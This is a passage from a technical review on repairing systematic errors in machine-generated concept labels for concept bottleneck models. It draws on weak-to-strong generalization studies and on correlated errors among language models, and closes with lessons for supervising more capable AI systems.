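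A stricter threshold would remove false positives but add false negatives, because it turns doubtful detections into negative labels. It also could not recover a pedestrian that the detector missed completely, since there is no box to examine.

With fixed rules, it would be better to leave a doubtful concept unlabelled and keep the image, because the task label would still apply. A "stop" label would allow three combinations of concepts, and training on other images might help the extractor choose between them.

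Another way to check a label is to compare its image with similar ones. *RCPN* (2025) starts from the class labels that CLIP assigns to unlabelled images. It estimates how reliable these labels are by comparing images within and between classes, then adjusts doubtful labels to agree with those of similar images.

The same idea could apply to concepts, and would help when the VLM's errors on similar images are independent. Suppose an image and its ten nearest neighbours all show a pedestrian, and the VLM mislabels each with an independent probability of 30%. A majority vote over the eleven labels is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if the VLM misses all dark-clothed pedestrians, and the neighbours of a dark-clothed pedestrian are other dark-clothed pedestrians, the vote is always wrong. The vote could also spread the error to a few nearby images that had correct labels.

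### Training methods for noisy labels

Noise-robust training leaves the labels as they are and is meant to keep the student from fitting the mistakes. In the most relevant experiments, Park and colleagues flipped human concept labels at random. Sharpness-aware minimisation gave modest gains on the standard CBM, but its effect varied across other designs. With 40% of labels flipped, it added 3.7 points of accuracy to one CBM variant, 0.1 to another and nothing to a third.

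Correcting uncertain concepts by hand at prediction time helped much more. The table shows task accuracy on CUB without sharpness-aware minimisation when a person corrects some of the 112 concepts in each test image.

| Share of labels flipped | No corrections | Ten random concepts | Ten most uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

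At 20% noise, ten well-chosen corrections more than make up for the bad labels. This requires someone to examine every new image, which is possible for x-rays but not in a moving car.

The student's uncertainty helps find random flips because they give similar images conflicting labels, which lowers its confidence. But if a VLM always labels lone pedestrians as red lights, the student can learn this consistent error with full confidence, and would be most uncertain about other concepts. Errors that contradict the rule are easier to find if the student also trains on the task labels, because the conflict leaves it uncertain.

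Park and colleagues also tested a form of correlated noise by corrupting concept labels only on images whose class label was wrong. Uncertainty still helped identify the vulnerable concepts. However, a VLM's noise is different because it depends on what the image shows. They leave the noise in machine-generated concept labels to future work.

### Voting among annotators

If three annotators each mislabel 20% of images independently, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of them. If each annotator's error rate is e, the majority vote's error rate is 3e² − 2e³, which is lower than e only if e is below one half.

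Shared errors quickly reduce this benefit. If all three annotators fail on the same 10% of images and make their remaining mistakes independently, the vote is wrong about 13% of the time. If they always fail on the same images, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

The five VLMs make shared errors on the pictures of animals with an extra leg. A vote among them would almost always return the usual number of legs, and their agreement would make that wrong answer look reliable. Correlated errors are also common among language models, on which many VLMs are built.

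A majority vote can fail even without shared errors if the annotators are weak. A rough estimate from the earlier Shapes3D audit assumes that CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3 have their average precision and recall on every concept and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote would then have a precision of about 0.30 and a recall of 0.26, compared with 0.32 and 0.30 for CLIP alone. On CUB, two weaker annotators could outvote Grounding DINO, which had by far the best scores. Using a small set of human labels to choose an annotator for each concept would make more sense.

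*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025) replaces the vote with a logical search. If one detector labels an object as a pedestrian and another labels it as a traffic cone, the program must reject at least one prediction because the object cannot be both. The program chooses whether to accept each model's predictions for each class, aiming to keep as many predictions as possible without a contradiction. Learned rules also flag predictions that are probably wrong.

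Trusting a model on some classes but not others helps when its errors are systematic. If a detector often mislabels cones as pedestrians, the program can reject its pedestrian detections and still use its car detections. However, if every detector mislabels the same pedestrian as a cone, there is no contradiction for the program to resolve.

A follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), uses only one fixed constraint, that an object belongs to one class. All knowledge of particular scenes is in the learned error-detection rules, so catching a mistake the models share depends on those rules. The constraint is also of limited use for concepts that describe a whole image, since one image can show both a pedestrian and a red light.

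### Revising labels until they fit the rules

Abductive learning can use the rules to revise labels as well as reject them. It trains the model on a combination of concepts that fits the task label, usually the one to which the current model assigns the highest probability (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Curriculum Abductive Learning*).

One example is the sum of two handwritten numbers, 13 and 73. The task label is 86, but 87 pairs of numbers have that sum and only one is correct. A wrong choice can reinforce itself in later rounds.

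A VLM's labels could make the first choice much better. Suppose the VLM reads the numbers as 15 and 73. They add up to 88 instead of the required 86, so at least one digit is wrong. Only two of the 87 possible pairs change a single digit: 13 and 73, or 15 and 71. If the VLM also reports how likely each digit is, the program may be able to choose between them. If it returns only the numbers, the program has no basis for choosing. If the correct pair is 13 and 73, choosing 15 and 71 would keep the original mistake and change a digit that the VLM had read correctly.

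In the driving task, revision can fail even when probabilities are available. The table shows two invented "stop" images of a pedestrian on a road with no red light. In the first, the VLM assigns a probability of 0.3 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a red light. In the second, the pedestrian wears dark clothes near a red shop sign, and the VLM assigns 0.05 to a pedestrian and 0.2 to a red light. The VLM's most probable report for both images is "neither", which contradicts the "stop" action.

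| Possible revision | Probability, first image | Probability, second image |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only (correct) | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Red light only | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 |

The revision is correct for the first image. For the second, it selects "red light only", which is consistent with the action but wrong. This replaces an error that the rule could detect with a label-preserving one, which no later check against the rule will find. If this happens on most images of dark-clothed pedestrians, the student will learn to report these pedestrians as red lights.

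A brief search found no published experiment that revises a VLM's concept labels in this way. The closest results are the BDD-OIA results described earlier, where letting a separate pre-trained network choose among the combinations gave more accurate concepts than choosing at random. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues conclude that abductive supervision prevented shortcuts on digit addition but not on BDD-OIA, and that it is not guaranteed to recover the true concepts. Concept supervision by people did not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA either, so part of the difficulty comes from the dataset.

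Hu and colleagues try to reduce wrong choices by introducing the rules in stages. Their method, C-ABL, groups related rules and starts with a small set involving only a few concepts. Once the model recognises those concepts better than chance, the method adds more rules and concepts. They prove that, under their assumptions, the number of candidates at each stage depends only on the newly added concepts. They also report better accuracy and more stable training than earlier versions of abductive learning on digit addition, a chess task and legal judgments.

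C-ABL selects training examples whose true concepts belong to the current stage and checks the accuracy of each concept before moving on. Both steps seem to require some knowledge of the true concepts. A VLM could supply that knowledge, but its errors would then affect the order of training as well as the labels. There is also little in the driving rule to divide into stages, since its two concepts are interchangeable from the start.

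Abductive revision also assumes that the rules are right. In the family-relationship example from Stein and colleagues, the program could not derive an answer from the correct relationships, so revision would replace them with false ones that produce the expected answer.

### Which repair removes which errors

The table applies these findings to a model with fixed rules. The first two rows are based on experiments that compared a VLM's concepts with human labels. The other rows are inferences from synthetic noise, class labels and the calculations above.

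| Repair | Random errors | Systematic errors that violate the rules | Systematic label-preserving errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels spread through embeddings | Avoids them by not using the VLM's labels | Corrects them if similar images have human labels | Corrects them if similar images have human labels |
| Human labels with a contrastive loss | Reduces them | Reduces them if the task label nearly determines the concepts | May create new ones if many situations share a task label |
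| Confidence filter | Removes those with low confidence | Misses confident errors | Misses confident errors |
| Agreement with neighbouring images | Corrects most of them | Leaves them if the neighbours share the error | Leaves them if the neighbours share the error |
| Noise-robust training | Small gains | Little reason to expect gains | Little reason to expect gains |
| Vote among annotators | Reduces them if each annotator is usually right | Corrects them if only a minority shares the error | Corrects them if only a minority shares the error |
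| Revision by the rules | Detects those that violate the rules | Detects them, but may choose the wrong correction | Leaves them unchanged |

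## Evidence from language models supervised by other models

Using a VLM to label images for a concept extractor is one case of a wider practice in which one model supplies training labels for another. Researchers have studied this practice in language models to learn whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. Some of their experiments changed the kind of mistake in the labels while keeping the number of mistakes the same, which the concept experiments above did not do.

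### The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard design at OpenAI. It involves three models:

- The supervisor is a small pretrained model that learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples.
- The student is a larger pretrained model that learns the task from the supervisor's labels.
- The ceiling is the same large model after training on correct labels.

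The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's improvement over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's improvement over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
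| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large models had already learned much of what they needed in pretraining, so the labels only had to show which task to perform. They also tried a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it worked slightly worse than ordinary training.

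The language models in these experiments came from the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old, but later studies still use the experimental design. A smaller experiment with images is closer to concept annotation. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 photographs, and the students were linear layers on top of DINO, a family of networks that learn from images without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images. The two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, so they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their ceilings.

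### Which mistakes a student copies

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by building a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly. They took the numerical features that a language model computes for science questions and gave the supervisor only some of them, but the student all of them. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Trained on these labels, the student became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

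A third version combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It removed the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, as the calculations for the driving rule predict.

Students learn a supervisor's mistakes fastest when the mistakes follow a simple pattern. When the researchers flipped the labels of the longest examples, students learned that pattern sooner than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. In the most extreme test, every question included the supervisor's answer, which made imitation trivial. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it. By the same reasoning, a VLM's mistakes on driving images should be most dangerous when they depend on something easy to see, such as a red shop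 sign.

Ordinary training showed a milder form of the problem. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, using correct labels to choose when to stop gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. Using the supervisor's labels gave a PGR 10 points lower than using correct labels, because a student can score well on the supervisor's labels by copying its mistakes. A developer who validates a concept extractor on held-out VLM labels has the same problem.

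Burns and colleagues trained a student on the supervisor's labels and then fitted a new linear layer to its features with correct labels. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for a linear layer on the untrained student's features and 82% for full training on correct labels, so training on flawed labels had improved the features. This suggests a repair that the VLM-CBM experiments above did not try, in which a concept extractor first learns from many VLM labels and then gets a new final layer fitted to human labels. It is unclear how few human labels would be enough.

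### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes. They point out that theories of label noise fit this situation poorly, because the supervisor gets certain inputs wrong every time rather than at random.

Their theory starts from the set of all inputs with the same true answer. The supervisor mislabels a share α of them, where α is below one half. Similar inputs, such as two paraphrases of a sentence, count as neighbours. If the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, copying a wrong label will often make it contradict correct labels nearby, which discourages copying the wrong label.

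A number c measures how closely the two groups are connected. With c = 0.8, the neighbours of any half of the correctly labelled inputs include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. (The theory requires this only for groups above a certain size that the student could produce.) If the student always gives neighbours the same answer and fits the labels reasonably well, its true error is at most

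(its disagreement with the labels) + α(1 − 1.5c)

When the wrongly labelled inputs form a region of their own, they have no correctly labelled neighbours, so c is 0. A student that fits all the labels then makes exactly the supervisor's mistakes, and the bound equals α.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule based on two words. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on embeddings from a pretrained language model.

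| True sentiment | Estimated c | Supervisor's error | Bound on the student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

On balance, the same student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews and none of those on positive reviews. The test was small, and the researchers could only estimate c with a heuristic search.

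The student also did fairly well on reviews with neither word, although it had no labels for such reviews. Its errors in the worst runs were 16% and 29%. This supports the earlier suggestion to leave doubtful concepts unlabelled.

The image network therefore partly determines whether a student can recover when the VLM misses pedestrians in dark clothes. If the network places them close to pedestrians in light clothes, the correct labels nearby can help the student recover. If it places them in a separate cluster, the student will probably copy the mistake. The theory gives no reason to expect recovery when the VLM reports every pedestrian as a red light, because no image of a pedestrian then has a correct label.

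### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later theory shows that a student can beat its supervisor for several reasons besides greater knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into greater capacity, different regularisation and early stopping. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a well-regularised student can compensate for a supervisor that overfitted its own training data. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies a model in which a student whose training stops early learns the supervisor's main pattern and little of the rest.

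Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a more general account for linear students trained with squared loss. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, e₁, and a part that it cannot, e₂. In the simplest case, with unlimited data,

supervisor's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

where A is the error that the student would have even with correct labels. The student inherits all of e₁ and none of e₂, so it beats its supervisor only if ‖e₂‖² is larger than A. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

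This may help explain why the DINO students beat AlexNet while Label-free CBM's concepts were no better than CLIP's. On Shapes3D and CelebA, Label-free CBM's student was a linear layer on CLIP's own image encoder, so it could reproduce nearly all of CLIP's mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the CUB student used a different network and did no better. The theorem also doesn't cover Label-free CBM's cubed-cosine loss.

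Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot show whether a supervisor is worth learning from. They construct two situations that have the same inputs and the same outputs from each supervisor. Learning from the first supervisor increases the error in one situation and reduces it in the other, so only correct labels can show which situation applies. Comparing supervisors with each other does not reveal the error they share.

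Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 language tasks. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the students before training, 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the trained students and 86.3% for students trained on correct labels. The PGR was therefore about 46%.

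The researchers then divided the test questions by which model could answer them. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time. Students had therefore drawn on their own knowledge and learned something new from the supervisor. Gains were smaller when the supervisor and student made similar mistakes before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

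Other work has studied when students fail to improve. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied cases such as cows, which usually stand on grass in photographs, and camels, which usually stand on sand. Their theory predicts that a student with enough labels will always improve on the supervisor if unusual photographs are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the images it labels. Otherwise, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. This is a concern for dashcam images because there is no reason to expect unusual scenes to be as common in them as in a VLM's training data.

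Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident produced consistent gains on several image benchmarks. But selecting examples by confidence is risky when the student has already learned a systematic mistake. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) focuses on strong students that become confidently wrong where the weak model has blind spots, and suggests using variation in the student's predictions as a warning sign.

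Some newer methods avoid copying the supervisor's answers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct copying limits a strong student to the weak model's level, so it instead transfers the difference between a better and a worse weak model. *Allspark* (2026) describes related methods that transfer the change that reinforcement learning makes to a weak model. Concept labels don't contain such a difference, since they record only the annotator's final answer.

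### Correlated errors among language models

Using several annotators helps only to the extent that they fail on different images. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. For 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

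Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their architectures and companies differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, so replacing weak annotators with better ones may make their votes less independent.

For yes-or-no concepts, two annotators that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the important question is how often they fail on the same image. The measure used by Goel and colleagues compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

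κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators that are each right on 90% of images would agree on 82% if their errors were independent. If they agree on 95%, κ is 0.72 and both are wrong on 7.5% of images, compared with 1% for independent errors.

Measurements published in 2026 also find strong correlations:

- *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems to four language models. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them, or 5.7%. Independent errors would produce that many only if the models were wrong about half the time.
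- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this comes from the task, since an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.
- In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. The usual formula for the effective number of independent forecasters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), then makes ten copies worth about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy 70.2%.

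*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. If heavy rain hides a pedestrian, several annotators may miss that pedestrian without sharing any bias. The majority vote is wrong whether the cause is rain or a shared bias, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a clearer image would help with the rain but not with the bias.

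Choosing annotators from different companies does not reliably prevent shared mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of providers or model families can overstate a system's diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave. For concept annotation, this means comparing the annotators' mistakes on the same human-labelled images.

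Correlated errors also distort audits in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overstated their accuracy because it accepted their wrong answers when it made the same mistakes. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the task. A strong VLM that checks a weaker VLM's concept labels may be similarly lenient. However, these studies used text, and the rate of shared mistakes on visual concepts could be quite different.

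### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

In both concept annotation and weak-to-strong training, the student learns from labels that include systematic mistakes, and scores computed without correct labels may not reveal them. Burns and colleagues could tell whether the student had learned the task or copied its supervisor's mistakes only because they had kept the correct answers. Similarly, a model can get a perfect action score in the driving task while relying on shortcuts that the score doesn't reveal.

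First, unlike the supervisors in the language experiments, the VLM is often more capable than its student. A small image network that has never learned about pedestrians has no knowledge of them for the labels to bring out, so we should not expect gains as large as those in the language experiments. The confidence loss could even do harm by reinforcing the network's early guesses, as seems to have happened in the abductive-learning experiments.

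Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is usually called knowledge distillation. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced accuracy on minority groups. A more capable annotator therefore does not guarantee that the smaller model will handle rare situations, such as a pedestrian on a road without a red light.

People can also check most visual concepts, which makes the supervision problem much easier. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, although concepts in x-rays require an expert. According to Li and Cai, the number of correct labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation. If all the supervisors make the same mistake, choosing among them does not remove it.

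Exact rules provide evidence that does not come from the annotator. Burns and colleagues suggest that logical consistency could help identify the right behaviour without correct labels, but open-ended tasks rarely have a complete set of rules. The language experiments had no such additional evidence, so their results may be too pessimistic about mistakes that contradict a rule, though not about mistakes that leave the label unchanged.

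### Lessons for the oversight of more capable models

Concept annotation has some advantages as a test case for AI oversight. The true concepts are known in synthetic datasets, so researchers can count each kind of mistake, and they can train many small students with little compute. Negative results are also informative, because if a model can satisfy exact rules with the wrong concepts, passing looser checks on a harder task is weak evidence that it has learned what its supervisor intended. Correlated errors are a further concern, because people may rely more on AI supervisors as mistakes become harder to find, while the supervisors come to miss more of the same ones.

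The comparison should not be taken too far. Burns and colleagues warn that their own experiments may be too optimistic, because future systems may be very good at predicting what people will say and so could easily imitate human mistakes. Such systems may also have knowledge that never appeared directly in their training data and is harder to bring out. Experiments with a small concept extractor test neither possibility. People's mistakes may also differ from those of a VLM, and the most effective repairs for concepts depend on someone who can recognise the right answer.

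Whether a conclusion carries over to concept annotation depends largely on whether it requires the student to know more than its supervisor. A mistake that fits all the available evidence will go unnoticed whichever model is more capable, so that lesson should carry over. Evidence about whether a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor has to come from students that are stronger than their supervisors. The AlexNet experiment suggests that such evidence could be gathered for concepts by having an old, weak VLM label them for a much better image network.
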